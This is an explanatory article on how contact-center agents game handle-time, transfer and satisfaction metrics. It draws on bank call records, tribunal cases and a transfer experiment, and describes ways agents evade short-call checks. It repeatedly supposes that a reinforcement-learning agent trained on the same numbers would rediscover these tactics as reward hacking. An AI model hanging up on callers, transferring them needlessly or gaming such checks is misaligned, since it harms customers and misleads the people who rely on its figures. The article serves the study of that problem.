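# How call-center agents game handle-time, resolution and satisfaction targets, and what a learning agent would rediscover

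## How contact centers measure their agents

A contact center handles a company's customer calls, chats and messages, while a call center handles only calls. The employees who serve customers are called agents. The software that connects callers to agents also times the agents, and managers use the resulting figures to plan staffing, award bonuses and discipline people. Agents can meet a target by serving callers well, but some instead hang up on slow callers, pass hard cases to other departments, mark open problems as solved, or tell customers which survey answer to give. These practices are metric gaming, which means improving a measured number in ways that don't serve its purpose. A machine-learning system trained on the same numbers might discover all of these shortcuts or only some, depending first on how centers compute the numbers.

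Live phone calls make up 62% of inbound contacts, compared with 19% for email and 8% for web chat, according to ContactBabel's industry survey, *The 2025 US Contact Center Decision-Makers’ Guide* (2025).

### One call, from the menu to the survey

Suppose a customer calls her phone company about a charge she doesn't recognize. *Telephone Call Centers*, a 2003 survey of the field by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, describes the route such a call takes. The telephone network passes on the number she is calling from and the number she dialed. She then reaches an automated menu, which handles many calls by itself, for example by reading out a balance or a departure time. This customer asks for a person, so a specialized switch, the automatic call distributor, connects her to a free agent with the right skills or, if there is none, puts her in a queue. If she hangs up before an agent answers, the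 center counts the call as abandoned, and it doesn't affect any agent's average. ContactBabel's US figures for 2024 show an average wait of 99 seconds and an abandonment rate of 8.9%.

When an agent answers, the caller's account appears on his screen. They talk, and he may put her on hold while he looks something up or transfer her to a colleague in billing. After the call, he still has notes to write or a credit to process, which the industry calls after-call work or wrap-up. An automated survey may then ask her to rate the contact. She may also call again. Gans and colleagues call these repeat callers "returns" and point out that a return can be good (she wants to buy something) or bad (a charge she called about is still there).

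The switches log each step of a call with the call's identification number, the action taken and the time since the previous action, so a center could in principle reconstruct each call from start to finish. In 2003 most centers kept only half-hourly averages, partly because storage had long been expensive. Current systems keep records of individual calls. AWS's *Data model for Connect Customer contact records*, the documentation for Amazon's contact-center software, lists separate fields for the seconds of conversation, hold and after-contact work, the number of holds and the longest hold. Another field, which AWS added for voice calls in February 2021 (AWS 2021), records which side ended the call. According to the documentation, when the customer's side disconnects, this field cannot distinguish poor reception from a deliberate hang-up. It also doesn't record why the agent's side disconnected.

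The system opens a new record each time it connects a customer to an agent, so a transferred call produces several records. AWS links these records so that a manager can follow the customer across them, but one agent's figures cover only that agent's part of the call.

### Handle time and transfers

Average handle time is the oldest of the agent metrics in spirit, a stopwatch reading divided by a count:

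average handle time = (talk time + hold time + after-call work) ÷ calls handled

If the agent in the example talks for 310 seconds, keeps the customer on hold for 60 and spends 50 on his notes, the call adds 420 seconds to the top of the fraction and one call to the bottom. That is close to the mean US service call, which ContactBabel puts at 423 seconds in 2024, up from 306 in 2012. Calls have presumably lengthened in part because menus and websites now handle the easy questions. US agents spend 49.6% of their time talking and 13.7% on wrap-up after the customer has left the line, so wrap-up takes more than a fifth of the two combined.

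Average handle time is divided by the number of calls, not the number of customers or problems. An agent who settles a dispute in one twelve-minute call averages 720 seconds. If the same dispute takes three four-minute calls, the average is 240 seconds, although the center has spent just as much time and the customer has had to phone three times.

Transfer rate is the number of calls an agent passes to another agent or department, divided by the number he handles. Managers read a high rate as a sign that the agent cannot or will not do the work himself. But some transfers are correct. Gans and colleagues describe centers with several levels of expertise, where agents are supposed to pass a call up until it reaches someone who can deal with it. In such a center, a front-line agent who never transferred a call would be a cause for concern. The rate is useful only when managers compare agents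 who receive the same mix of calls.

### Three ways to count a solved problem

First-contact resolution is the share of problems that a center counts as solved at the customer's first contact. A phone switch can log when a call ended but not whether a disputed charge was actually removed, so centers rely on at least one of three substitutes, and often on several.

An agent can record whether a call solved the customer's problem by choosing a "disposition code" from a list when the call ends. Of the US centers in ContactBabel's survey, 83% use these codes, 67% ask the customer in an automated survey after the call, and 73% treat the problem as solved if the customer does not call again within a set number of days, known as the repeat-contact window. More managers rate this last method "very useful" (34%) than the agents' codes (25%) or the post-call survey (9%).

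Each substitute has a different weakness. The agent knows what he did on the account, but he has an interest in reporting the problem as resolved. The customer has no such conflict of interest, but she gets the survey minutes after the call, when all she has is a promise that the credit will appear on next month's bill. The window is based on what she does, but a customer who doesn't call back may have given up, sent an email that nobody matched to the call, or moved to a competitor. If the window is seven days and she calls on the eighth, the first call still counts as resolved. A customer who calls back on Thursday about a new handset will also count unfairly against Monday's agent unless the center compares the reasons for the two calls.

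Agents often aren't to blame for repeat calls. In 44% of the US centers, failures elsewhere in the business, such as a late delivery or a faulty billing run, cause more than a quarter of call-backs. An agent who answers a question about a refund perfectly still loses credit for resolving the call if the finance department forgets to send the money.

Centers measure resolution over windows ranging from a day to a month, and no standard sets the length, so a resolution rate means little without the rule used to count it. Colchester City Council's *Customer Contact Centre performance results for 2025/2026* show 98% or 99% of telephone contacts resolved first time in each month from April to July, against a target of 90%. The percentages alone don't show whether this reflects simple enquiries and good staff or a generous counting rule.

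### Satisfaction scores

After the contact, the center asks the customer for a rating, often from 1 to 5. It turns the ratings into a satisfaction score by taking either the average or the share of customers who gave the top rating, known in the trade as "top box". If one agent gets six ratings of 5, two of 4 and two of 1, and another gets ten ratings of 4, both average 4.0. But the second agent, who had no unhappy customers, gets a top-box score of zero, while the first gets 60%.

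For the Net Promoter Score, a company instead asks customers how likely they are to recommend it, on a scale from 0 to 10. Customers who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, those who answer 7 or 8 are passives, and those who answer 0 to 6 are detractors.

Net Promoter Score = percentage of promoters − percentage of detractors

A Net Promoter Score runs from −100 to +100. It changes only when an answer crosses a threshold, so a furious customer who answers 0 lowers it as much as a lukewarm one who answers 6. A small change at a threshold can have a large effect: an agent with 20 responses in a month gains five points when one customer moves from 8 to 9. The agent may also lose points for things he doesn't control, since the customer is judging the company, including its prices and products.

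Satisfaction and Net Promoter scores both leave out customers who don't answer the survey. Even so, in ContactBabel's US survey, 84% of centers use a satisfaction score as a benchmark and 71% use Net Promoter, and in half of them top management judges the customer-experience program mainly by one of the two. Call Centre Helper's *What Good Contact Centre Performance Looks Like… and Why Most Fall Short* gives no average satisfaction score for comparing centers, because scores vary too much by sector, use case and method of measurement.

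### Why managers count seconds

Agents are the main expense. Gans and colleagues put human resources at 60–70% of a call center's operating costs, and Aksin, Armony and Mehrotra (2007), in *The Modern Call Center*, give 60–80%. Handle time determines how many agents a center needs, through a formula that planners call the offered load:

offered load = calls arriving per minute × average handle time in minutes

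A center's load is the number of agents it would need if all of them were busy without a pause. Gans and colleagues describe a large center that receives 2,850 calls every half hour, or 95 a minute, with a handle time of one minute, so its load is 95 agents. The center puts 100 on the phones, which keeps each of them busy 95% of the time and leaves five agents' worth of slack for moments when calls bunch together.

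That slack is thinner than it looks. In the standard queueing model, known as Erlang C, a caller who has to wait at all waits on average for

handle time ÷ (agents on duty − offered load)

which here is 60 ÷ 5, or 12 seconds. Let handle time creep up to 62 seconds, and the load rises to about 98.2 agents. The slack shrinks to 1.8, and the average wait for those who queue almost triples, to 34 seconds. At 64 seconds the load exceeds 100 and, on paper, the queue grows without end. Real queues do not, because callers give up, which the model ignores. Still, the arithmetic explains why a supervisor worries about an agent who runs a few seconds over. It works in the other direction too. Gans and colleagues mention five seconds off the average as the sort of objective that upper management hands down, and in this center that would cut the load by about eight agents in every half hour.

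*Service times in call centers* (Gans, Liu and colleagues, 2010) reports an estimate by managers of large call centers that one second of average call time can be worth millions of dollars a year. This can only be true of very big operations. If calls average 200 seconds, one second is half a percent of the work, so a center that saves $1 million by cutting it must spend about $200 million a year on payroll for call handling. A thirty-seat center also saves money by shortening calls, but far less.

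### From metrics to scorecards

The call system can store most of these statistics for each agent as well as for the whole center, and Gans and colleagues note that employers use the individual figures to check compliance and as part of incentive pay. Centers usually combine the metrics into a weighted scorecard, which they use to decide an agent's bonus, shifts or discipline. In an invented example, a center scores each agent out of 100, with 40% of the weight on satisfaction, 30% on first-contact resolution, 20% on handle time and 10% on keeping to the schedule. An agent who scores 90 or more earns a bonus and chooses his shifts before his colleagues. (Many centers give first choice by seniority, but a score can be used instead.) An agent who scores below 70 for two months gets a warning, and a third month puts his job at risk.

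The weights in a scorecard like that determine how much satisfaction an agent can give up for a shorter call without lowering his score, since the two often conflict. The cut-offs determine when an extra point is worth having. In the last week of the month, one more point earns the bonus for an agent on 89 but makes no difference to a colleague on 80.

Centers can also score what agents say. Traditionally, a supervisor listens to a random sample of each agent's calls and checks, for instance, whether the agent used the customer's name. Software can now score every conversation, and 40% of the US centers in ContactBabel's 2025 survey use some form of automated call analysis, though they may not all use it to grade individual agents.

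Few managers name handle time as their most important metric. In the US survey, 33% put customer satisfaction or Net Promoter first, 13% put first-contact resolution first, and 1% chose average call duration. ContactBabel's *The UK Contact Centre Decision-Makers’ Guide 2025* (2025), based on 228 managers and directors surveyed in late 2024, reports similar shares of 41%, 13% and 2%. A year later, according to a sponsor's summary of ContactBabel's *The UK Contact Centre Decision-Makers’ Guide 2026* (2026), 54% ranked first-contact resolution as their top metric for customer experience. That question is narrower, so the rise from 13% is not evidence that managers' priorities changed.

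Contact centers still track call duration. These surveys ask what matters most, and a center can rank call duration last and still put it on every agent's scorecard. ContactBabel's *The 2026-27 US Contact Center HR & Operational Benchmarking Report* (2026), which draws on 190 US centers surveyed in early 2026, still benchmarks call duration, transfer rates, first-contact resolution and wrap-up time. *11 New Contact Center Metrics for 2026* (Mitchell, 2026) lists handle time and repeat contacts among the things service leaders track, before proposing additions. None of these sources reports how much handle time counts toward individual agents' pay. The closest evidence is a question in the 2025 US survey about what stops agents from helping customers more effectively. 22% of centers agreed that a strong focus on cost-based metrics was to blame and half disagreed, though agents might answer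 differently.

### Gaming, error, sabotage and orders

Suppose the call from the customer with the strange charge ends after two minutes with the charge still on her bill. If the agent cut the line to protect his average handle time, he was gaming the metric. If he hit the wrong key, or misread the account and believed the credit had gone through, he made an honest error, even if it improved his figures. If he cut her off to hurt her because she had insulted him, he committed sabotage, which is deliberate harm to a customer, co-worker or employer, whether or not it improves a metric. If management had told all agents to end billing calls at two minutes, he was following company policy, even if the policy was bad.

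One test for gaming is whether an agent would still hang up on callers if the center stopped measuring handle time. An agent who was gaming the measure would no longer have a reason to. Clumsy agents would still hit the wrong key, angry ones would still punish rude callers, and those following an order would keep watching the clock until someone withdrew it. Real cases can be less clear. If a supervisor praises the lowest average handle times on the team and never asks how the agents achieved them, the agents may reasonably take that as an order even though none was given.

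The call record could be identical in all four cases, with the same duration and the same code for a disconnection on the agent's side. Showing that agents game a metric therefore requires further evidence, such as recordings, testimony, or a pattern across thousands of calls that accident would not produce.

In reinforcement learning, software called a learning agent is trained by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. An episode is the stretch of interaction over which the reward is added up, such as one conversation. The policy is the learning agent's rule for choosing what to do in each situation, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward per episode. When a policy earns a high reward without producing the result its designers wanted, researchers call it reward hacking, which is metric gaming by a learning agent.

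## Hanging up on callers to shorten the average call

The quickest way to lower average handle time is to hang up before the customer explains what she wants. The fullest evidence that agents do this comes from a small call center at an Israeli bank, which gave researchers a record of every call it received in 1999.

### A year of calls at an Israeli bank

Brown, Gans and colleagues, in *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (2005), studied more than 1.2 million calls to a bank. An automated menu handled about 750,000, and in the other 450,000 the customer asked for an agent. The call center had at most 13 regular agents, five agents for users of the bank's website and one supervisor on duty at a time. They answered about 80% of the customers who asked for an agent, and the other 20% gave up waiting.

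The center's manager found that agents were hanging up on customers to get extra rest, and in October the center took steps to stop them. The share of answered calls that lasted less than 10 seconds fell from 7% between January and October to 2% in November and December, and the mean call length rose from 185 seconds to 200.

*Empirical Analysis of a Call Center* (Mandelbaum, Sakov and Zeltyn, 2001) breaks down the same records by month and by agent. The share of calls under 10 seconds peaked at 8.8% in May, was still 5.1% in October and then dropped to 2.2%. One agent accounted for 4,825 of these short calls in the first ten months, nearly a quarter of the center's total. In July, 865 of the 2,416 calls this agent took ended within 10 seconds. In November, 4 of 1,793 did. A colleague who took 12,766 calls between January and October had 118 short ones, under 1%. Bad lines and impatient customers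 would have affected both agents, and their effect on one agent would not have ended as soon as management stepped in.

### What a five-second call does to the average

If p is the share of calls that agents cut off, then

average = (1 − p) × length of an ordinary call + p × length of a cut call

If a cut call lasts 5 seconds and an ordinary one 204, then with 2% of calls cut, the average is 0.98 × 204 + 0.02 × 5, or about 200 seconds, which matches the average for November and December. With 7% cut, the average is about 190 seconds. On these assumptions, the extra hang-ups account for about 10 seconds of the 15-second difference between the two periods, or about two thirds.

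That assumes nothing else changed, but the mix of calls did. Calls from users of the bank's website, which averaged about 400 seconds late in the year, made up roughly 3% of answered calls up to October and 8% afterward, according to the monthly counts in Mandelbaum and colleagues. This shift alone would have added about 11 seconds to the average. The two effects together exceed the 15 seconds observed, so other calls must have become somewhat shorter. Ten seconds is still a reasonable estimate of the effect of the extra hang-ups, but the gap between the two averages can't confirm it.

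The effect can be much larger for a single agent. The agent with 865 short calls in July averaged 140 seconds per call, against 182 for the whole center. Without the short calls, counted at five seconds each, the agent's average rises to about 215 seconds and the center's to just under 200. The agent was therefore slower than average with the customers they served, but had a handle time almost a quarter below the center's average.

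Hanging up also increases the number of calls handled, because many of the customers still need help and call back. If 100 customers each need a 204-second call, the agents have 20,400 seconds of work. If the agents hang up on seven of them after five seconds, and all seven call back and get through, the center logs 107 calls and 20,435 seconds. The average call falls from 204 seconds to 191 and the call count rises by 7%, although the agents have helped the same 100 people and spent 35 seconds longer doing it.

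The agent who hangs up benefits even more than the center does. If the customer calls back, the call goes to whoever is free, and with a dozen people on duty that is usually someone else. The first agent keeps the five-second call on his record, and a colleague gets the long one, with a customer who may by now be angry. The first agent probably has no notes to write, either. In July the agent with the 865 short calls had the third-highest call count among the center's long-serving staff. If upper management wants to cut a 204-second average by five seconds, an agent can do this by hanging up on one caller in forty.

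At the bank, though, the reported motive was rest. An agent who wants a break would keep hanging up even if the center stopped measuring handle time, so this was not clearly metric gaming, even though it improved the figures. (Hanging up presumably works as a way to rest because nobody questions a pause between calls when the agent's daily count looks normal.) Brown and colleagues add that agents elsewhere often hang up because of badly designed incentives, especially ones that put too much weight on short talk times or on the number of calls. Gans and colleagues say much the same in their survey of the field. The bank's records show that agents hang up, and the arithmetic shows that a handle-time target would reward them for it. But neither group gives figures from another center, so the claim that such targets are often the cause rests on the researchers' judgment. A learning agent would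 not need rest, but a handle-time target would still reward it for hanging up.

### Losing a caller without hanging up

An agent can also shorten a call by getting the customer to hang up. He can say that the system is down and ask her to ring back in the afternoon. She ends the call politely after 30 or 40 seconds, and in the log the call looks like a simple enquiry.

An agent can also put the caller on hold and let the call drop, which passes for a technical fault. Hold time counts toward handle time, so this helps his average only if the call drops soon. A customer who holds for four minutes before giving up adds those four minutes to his total. But an agent who wants a rest would prefer the long hold, so a manager who finds many long holds that end in a disconnection is more likely to be dealing with someone who is tired or idle than with someone protecting his average.

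Agents can also end a call by staying silent until the caller hangs up. In the Employment Tribunal's *Mr MJ Ritchie v HBOS Plc*, a case against a British banking group, a list of one agent's calls included 69 in which the person on the line said "hello" up to three times, got no response and hung up. The employer suspected call cutting and questioned him in December 2018. The list didn't show whether each person was a customer or a colleague trying to transfer one, so it is unclear how many customers he ignored, if he ignored any.

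In live chat, an agent can leave a request unanswered, which adds nothing to their handle time. Legal-Island's *Marc Van Rompaey v Concentrix Europe Ltd* (2016) summarizes a case from Northern Ireland in which a company accused a customer support worker of doing this. According to the company, some of the requests went to his co-workers and some customers gave up. If a co-worker picks up the chat, the customer may not notice anything wrong.

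### Short-call reports and how to stay off them

Hang-ups are hard to detect from average call lengths. The bank's agents answered roughly 35 calls in a typical half hour, and call lengths had a standard deviation of 238 seconds, so the half-hourly average would move by about 40 seconds through chance alone and nobody would notice a drop of 10 seconds. Monthly averages were little better. April, when 7.6% of calls lasted less than 10 seconds, had a longer average than December, when 2.2% did. Gans and colleagues point out that the problem is immediately obvious in records of individual calls. The bank had those records, but it took at least ten months to find the cause, and it looked only after an unreasonable number of customers had complained about being disconnected.

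A short-call report, which counts each agent's calls below some threshold, such as 10 or 20 seconds, would have been quicker. Some short calls have innocent causes, such as wrong numbers and lost signals, and about 2% of the bank's calls were still under 10 seconds after the crackdown. Managers therefore have to compare an agent with colleagues who take similar calls. At the bank this would have been easy, because short calls made up 36% of one agent's calls in July and 1% of another's.

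The next step is to check which side ended each short call and, where it was the agent's, to listen to the recording.

An agent who knows the threshold can wait until it has passed before hanging up. Hanging up after 5 seconds saves him 199 seconds, and hanging up after 25 still saves him 179. To catch this, a center can list every call that the agent's side ended, whatever its length, or look for a cluster of calls just above the threshold. The bank's agents don't seem to have switched to later hang-ups, since calls of between 10 and 30 seconds made up about 5% of the total both before and after the crackdown.

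An agent can defeat a check on who ended the call by getting the customer to hang up first, for instance by staying silent. An agent can also enter a false reason for the call ending. HRD's *Agent worked in a 'highly sensitive and confidential' industry* covers a debt-collection agent in Australia whose employer dismissed her over hang-ups and inaccurate timesheets. She had allegedly misrepresented in her records why the calls ended early. The Fair Work Commission, the country's workplace tribunal, upheld the dismissal.

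### Dismissals and a prosecution

The most detailed account of a dismissal for hanging up on callers is in the Employment Tribunal case *Ms M McCollin v Telecom Service Centres Ltd* (2022). The company, which traded as Webhelp UK, answered calls in Glasgow for the supermarket chain Sainsbury's. A team manager listened to one agent's calls from June 2019 and concluded that she had ended 62 of 129 early, when customers were upset or unhappy. He later told the tribunal that these were "amongst the most blatant unreasonable disconnects" he had ever heard. A trace report gave the date, time and exit reason for each of the 62.

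Her explanation changed as the case went on. At the first meeting she blamed faults in the phone system and said someone was tampering with it to make her look bad. A week later she said poor eyesight might have made her press the wrong button. At her appeal she added a lack of training, drowsiness from medication and customers she couldn't hear. The company accepted before the tribunal that she had several disabling conditions, including carpal tunnel syndrome, which affects the hands. But the manager who heard her appeal thought the disconnections were too numerous and too scattered to have a medical cause, and he upheld her dismissal for gross misconduct. The tribunal rejected her claims of discrimination and her claim for notice pay. She had not claimed unfair dismissal, so it did not have to rule on whether the dismissal was fair.

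She may have been trying to lower her handle time. On 12 June, in the middle of the month in question, her line manager had talked to her about how her health was affecting it. But the manager who listened to the calls described customers who were upset, and an agent might want to get away from those even if nobody was timing her. Upset customers may also take longer to deal with, so the two motives would often lead her to hang up on the same people. The company didn't need to establish her motive, because its rules treated deliberately cutting customers off as gross misconduct whatever the reason. Its contracts with clients also set service levels, and it could face financial penalties for missing them.

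In the Employment Tribunal case *Ms P Connelly v MYCITYDEAL Ltd*, the employer did name a metric as the aim, but a higher number was better. The company said it had dismissed a worker partly for making fake calls to inflate her average call time. If the accusation was true, she changed her call time in whichever direction made her look better, as an agent gaming the metric would.

A 911 emergency operator in Houston hung up on callers. KACU's *Former 911 Operator Who Cut Short Thousands Of Calls Is Sentenced* (2018) describes several of the calls. In March 2016, a man asked for an ambulance because his wife had collapsed with a blood clot moving to her lungs. The operator said OK and hung up. He called again, an ambulance came and his wife survived. Days later, the operator cut off an engineer in mid-sentence when he called after running out of a convenience store during an armed robbery.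 He reached a different operator on his second attempt, but by the time the police arrived, the store manager had been shot dead. The operator was also recorded saying "Ain't nobody got time for this" after a security guard tried to report two cars speeding on the interstate.

The 911 operator had worked at the Houston Emergency Center for about a year and a half when a monthly audit showed that many of her calls lasted less than 20 seconds, according to ClickOnDetroit's *former 911 operator sentenced to 10 days in jail for hanging up*. Prosecutors put the number of short calls in the thousands. The center fired her in 2016, and in April 2018 a jury found her guilty of interfering with emergency telephone calls, a misdemeanor. She received 10 days in jail and 18 months of probation. Her lawyer said that they would appeal and that the center's phone system did not handle calls properly.

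She had no evident metric to improve by hanging up. She reportedly told the police she simply didn't want to talk to anyone, and her lawyer said she had been going through a hard time. Removing a handle-time target would not have stopped her.

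## Transferring callers who could have been helped

Agents who hang up on callers risk dismissal. Transferring a caller can end the agent's part of the call almost as quickly, and a manager who looks at the call record can't tell whether the agent could have solved the problem himself. His average handle time covers only his own part of the call, so he lowers it whenever he passes on a call that he would otherwise have had to finish. His transfer rate goes up, but that matters to him only if the center scores it. (An agent may also transfer an angry caller so that a colleague gets her survey.)

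### A second attempt or the next caller

Researchers call an agent in this position a gatekeeper, because he decides which callers reach a more skilled and more expensive expert. *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) describes a gatekeeper who diagnoses each customer's problem, then either tries to solve it or refers her to a specialist. The more complex the problem, the less likely he is to solve it. Shumsky and Pinker use the costs of treatment by the gatekeeper and by the specialist to work out how often the firm would want him to refer customers, and they look for a form of pay that would lead him to refer that often.

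*The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) models how an agent behaves under a given form of pay. The agent has a list of possible fixes to try in order, and he knows how long each one takes and how likely it is to work. The simplest version has two fixes. If the first works, the agent earns a reward and takes the next call. If it fails, he can spend more time on the second or transfer the caller, which earns him nothing and may bring a penalty. The second fix always works when the first has failed, so every caller he transfers is someone he could have helped.

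If another caller is always waiting, the agent's best policy is whichever of these two earns more per unit of time:

always transfer = (p × r − (1 − p) × c) ÷ t₁

always continue = r ÷ (t₁ + (1 − p) × t₂)

Here p is the chance that the first attempt works, r is the reward for a solved problem, c is the penalty for a transfer, and t₁ and t₂ are the times the two attempts take. Each formula divides the agent's expected points from one caller by the expected time spent on that caller.

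Suppose an agent earns 100 points for each problem solved. The first attempt takes 10 time units and works half the time, the second takes 30 and always works, and a transfer takes no time and loses no points. An agent who always transfers after a failed first attempt earns an average of (0.5 × 100) ÷ 10 = 5 points per time unit. An agent who always makes the second attempt earns 100 ÷ (10 + 0.5 × 30) = 4. Over 200 time units, the first agent can expect to take 20 calls, solve ten problems and transfer ten callers, for 1,000 points. The second can expect to take eight calls and solve all eight problems, for 800 points.

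The agent who transfers therefore solves more problems than the one who doesn't, because he spends all his time on quick attempts. But somebody else has to deal with the ten callers he passed on, and his points don't reflect that work.

With no penalty, transferring earns the agent more whenever t₂ is greater than t₁ ÷ p. In the example, an agent who makes only first attempts solves a problem every 20 time units on average, so a second attempt that takes 30 earns points more slowly than moving to the next call. One that took 15 would earn them faster. A penalty of 10 points per transfer reduces the earnings from always transferring to (50 − 5) ÷ 10, or 4.5 points per time unit, which is still more than the 4 from continuing. Continuing earns more only if the penalty exceeds 20 points per transfer.

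An agent has an even stronger reason to transfer callers if the center scores only handle time. His average handle time is 10 if he transfers after one failed attempt and 25 if he always continues, and he could bring it close to zero by transferring everyone immediately. In the model, he makes a first attempt only because he earns points for solved problems.

### What people did with the same choice

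Hathaway and colleagues turned the model into a game and recruited players on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. 273 participants remained after the researchers excluded those who failed a comprehension check. Each player had 200 time units per round and chose whether to continue or transfer the call after every failed first attempt.

In the example above, where transferring is always the better choice, players transferred on average 68% of the callers they could have transferred. With the 10-point penalty, the average fell to 55%, although the best policy was still to transfer every time. When the second attempt took only 15 time units, continuing was the better choice, but players still transferred 36% of callers without the penalty and 26% with it.

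Some of the drop from 68% to 55% is reasonable, since the penalty cuts the advantage of transferring from 25% to 12.5%. To test whether players were overreacting, the researchers compared games in which that advantage was the same. In a game with no penalty and a second attempt of 25 time units, transferring was also 12.5% better than continuing, but players transferred 65% of callers, ten points more than in the game with the penalty. A statistical model fitted to all the games estimated the overreaction at 14.4 percentage points when the two choices were equally good. The overreaction nearly disappeared when the right choice was more obvious. In two games where transferring was about 25% better, players transferred 68% of callers without a penalty and 66% with one.

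Hathaway and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a mental shortcut. Weighing time against points is hard, so a player who sees that transferring loses points may decide that transfers are bad. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for how each player felt about losses, so it doesn't seem to come only from players hating to lose points more than they liked winning them. Players also seemed to be thinking beyond the next few moments, because models that gave less weight to later earnings fitted the data worse.

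In a second experiment, with 121 participants, the queue was sometimes empty, so a player who transferred a caller might have to wait for the next one. When a second attempt took 30 time units, the best policy was to transfer only if somebody was waiting. Players transferred 65% of callers when the queue had people in it and 40% when it was empty, and they showed no general tendency to overreact or underreact to the queue. A manager could use the timing of transfers to guess at an agent's motives. An agent who wants more points has reason to transfer when the queue is long, while one who wants a rest has reason to transfer when it is empty.

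The stakes in these games were tiny. Ten points were worth one cent, so the difference between the better and worse policy in the main example came to about 20 cents a round. The games also left out the feelings that come from dealing with a real customer. An agent who has spent ten minutes with a worried caller may want to see her problem through, or may badly want to get rid of her. The experiments are good evidence that people respond to the time and points at stake, and respond clumsily to penalties, but we can learn little from them about how often real agents transfer callers they could have helped.

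An agent's incentive to transfer callers also depends on the agent's time being scarce. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, extend the model to chatbots that pass difficult requests to human experts. A chatbot can handle an almost unlimited number of customers at once, so transferring one doesn't free it to serve another. The chatbot would gain nothing from an early transfer unless its designers rewarded short conversations or penalized failed attempts.

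### A bank changes its scorecard

The experiments grew out of a change at a mid-sized US bank whose call center serves about 3 million consumers and small-business owners. In late 2017, its managers looked at the transfers that agents made at their own discretion. When customers needed help getting into online banking, agents' transfer rates ranged from 3.8% to 36.9%.

Chance explains part of a range like that. If every agent had the same underlying rate of 13.6%, the median in the six months before the bank acted, an agent with 100 such calls could easily have a rate anywhere between 7% and 20%. Among 200 agents, one or two might get as low as 4% by luck. But luck would almost never produce 36.9%. The comparison covers a single type of request, so taking more mortgage or fraud calls wouldn't explain that rate either. The agents with the highest rates must have been less able or less willing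 to solve the problem, unless the phone system was sending them harder versions of it.

On April 1, 2018, the bank introduced a new scorecard that affected agents' bonuses and shifts. *Tackling Transferred Calls Through Your Agent Scorecard*, an ICMI article by one of the researchers, explains the scoring. The old productivity score included handle time and after-call work, which left agents free to shorten their calls by transferring them. Under the new score, every call started at 80 points. The agent could earn up to 20 more by solving or transferring the call in less than 85% of the average time for calls of that kind, but lost 20 for transferring it.

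A problem solved quickly was therefore worth up to 100 points and a slow transfer 60. A very quick transfer and a slow solution were both worth 80. The bank wanted agents to hand over long cases early and keep the short ones, and this scoring discouraged them from transferring easy calls. On a hard call, however, an agent would have earned the same score whether he transferred the caller at once or spent half an hour fixing her problem. ICMI gives the range for each call as 0 to 100, but these rules never produce a score below 60, so the bank may also have deducted points for very long calls. In that case, transferring a hard call at once would have scored higher than solving it slowly.

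In the six months after the change, the median transfer rate on online-banking requests fell by about a third, from 13.6% to 8.9%. The heaviest transferrers, those above the 85th percentile, did not show the same drop.

The timing suggests that the scorecard worked, but the bank changed it for everyone at once, leaving no agents on the old scorecard for comparison. If the bank had also redesigned its login page that spring, fewer customers would have called with difficult problems and the median might have fallen anyway. Better training, or supervisors talking about transfers over the winter, could have had the same effect. Hathaway and colleagues compared 201 agents who had handled at least 100 of these requests in the six months before the change with 216 who did so in the six months after. These weren't all the same people, so some of the drop could come from agents leaving and others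 joining. The season is a less likely explanation, because comparing a full year on each side gives a similar fall, from 13.9% to 9.8%. If the bank had introduced the scorecard in half of its teams first, the difference between the two halves would have been much better evidence.

The incentive was also small, which is another reason for caution. An agent who cut his transfer rate from 13.6% to 8.9% avoided the 20-point deduction on 4.7% of these calls. That raised his average by 0.94 points out of 100, but only if he solved the extra calls as quickly as he used to transfer them. A point can matter to someone just below a bonus cut-off, but for most agents it seems a weak reason to change how they work. Perhaps they responded to the message that management disliked transfers, much as the players in the experiment did.

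Hathaway and colleagues suspect that transfer rates may have fallen too far. An agent who fears the deduction might keep a caller on the line while he tries things he doesn't understand, when an expert could have helped her in two minutes. The bank's transfer figures would still improve because he didn't transfer her.

### Dell's misdirected calls

A high transfer rate can also arise when agents have little choice. *Dell Focuses on Customer Service* (Elfenbein, 2006) excerpts a June 2006 *BusinessWeek* interview with Richard Hunter, a former manufacturing executive who had recently taken over customer service at the computer maker Dell. Hunter said that Dell received half a million calls a week from consumers and was transferring close to 45% of them, which he compared to "delivering materials to the wrong factory 45% of the time".

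Hunter blamed rules that management had introduced to save money, and gave Dell's specialized phone queues as an example. One queue handled only hardware problems with consumers' Dimension desktops, and another handled only the same problems for small businesses. A customer with a laptop could reach a desktop technician, who had to send her elsewhere even if he wanted to help. Some customers went through agents in four countries.

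Dell gave a similar explanation in a post on its own site, apparently from the same summer. As the company grew, the divisions that sold to consumers, small businesses and corporations each developed their own policies, so solving one problem often required several groups. Agents had to transfer calls because they could see only "their small piece of the pie". In a second post, *The Telephone System… Getting It Right*, Dell admitted that even the agents found it hard to know where to send people.

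Most of the remedies Dell described were changes to the phone system. It simplified the automated menu and replaced company jargon with words customers used, so that a caller who said "notebook" or "portable" would reach someone who knew about laptops. It also encouraged customers to enter a code that identified their computer. Dell said these changes led to about 15,000 fewer transfers a week than three months earlier. If that figure covers the same calls as Hunter's, the changes removed about 7% of transfers, a modest result, though the work was still under way. The figure doesn't show how many of the remaining transfers were the agents' fault.

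Lean Blog's *Once Again, Dell is Not TPS* (2006) describes Hunter's plan to give call-center workers a colored flag to raise, copied from the signals factory workers use to call for help. An agent who got stuck could presumably raise the flag to bring the expert to the call instead of transferring the customer.

A penalty for transfers would have done little good at Dell while the queues stayed as they were. The desktop technician would have had to either lose points or try to repair a laptop he hadn't been trained on.

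But some of Dell's incentives did encourage agents to pass callers on. In *Identifying System-Wide Contact Center Cost Reduction Opportunities Through Lean, Customer-Focused IT Metrics*, a master's thesis based on seven months inside the company, Sen (2009) points to cost per call, which is a center's total operating cost divided by its number of calls. Agents rewarded on this measure have a reason to transfer customers before solving their problems, because shorter calls cost less. Dell also paid outside companies to run some of its centers, often by the call, and some contracts added a bonus for reducing the cost per call. A company paid by the call would earn more from several short calls than from one long call that solved the problem. Sen doesn't estimate how many transfers these incentives caused, so Dell's 45% can't be divided between bad routing and gaming.

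### Telling a needless transfer from a necessary one

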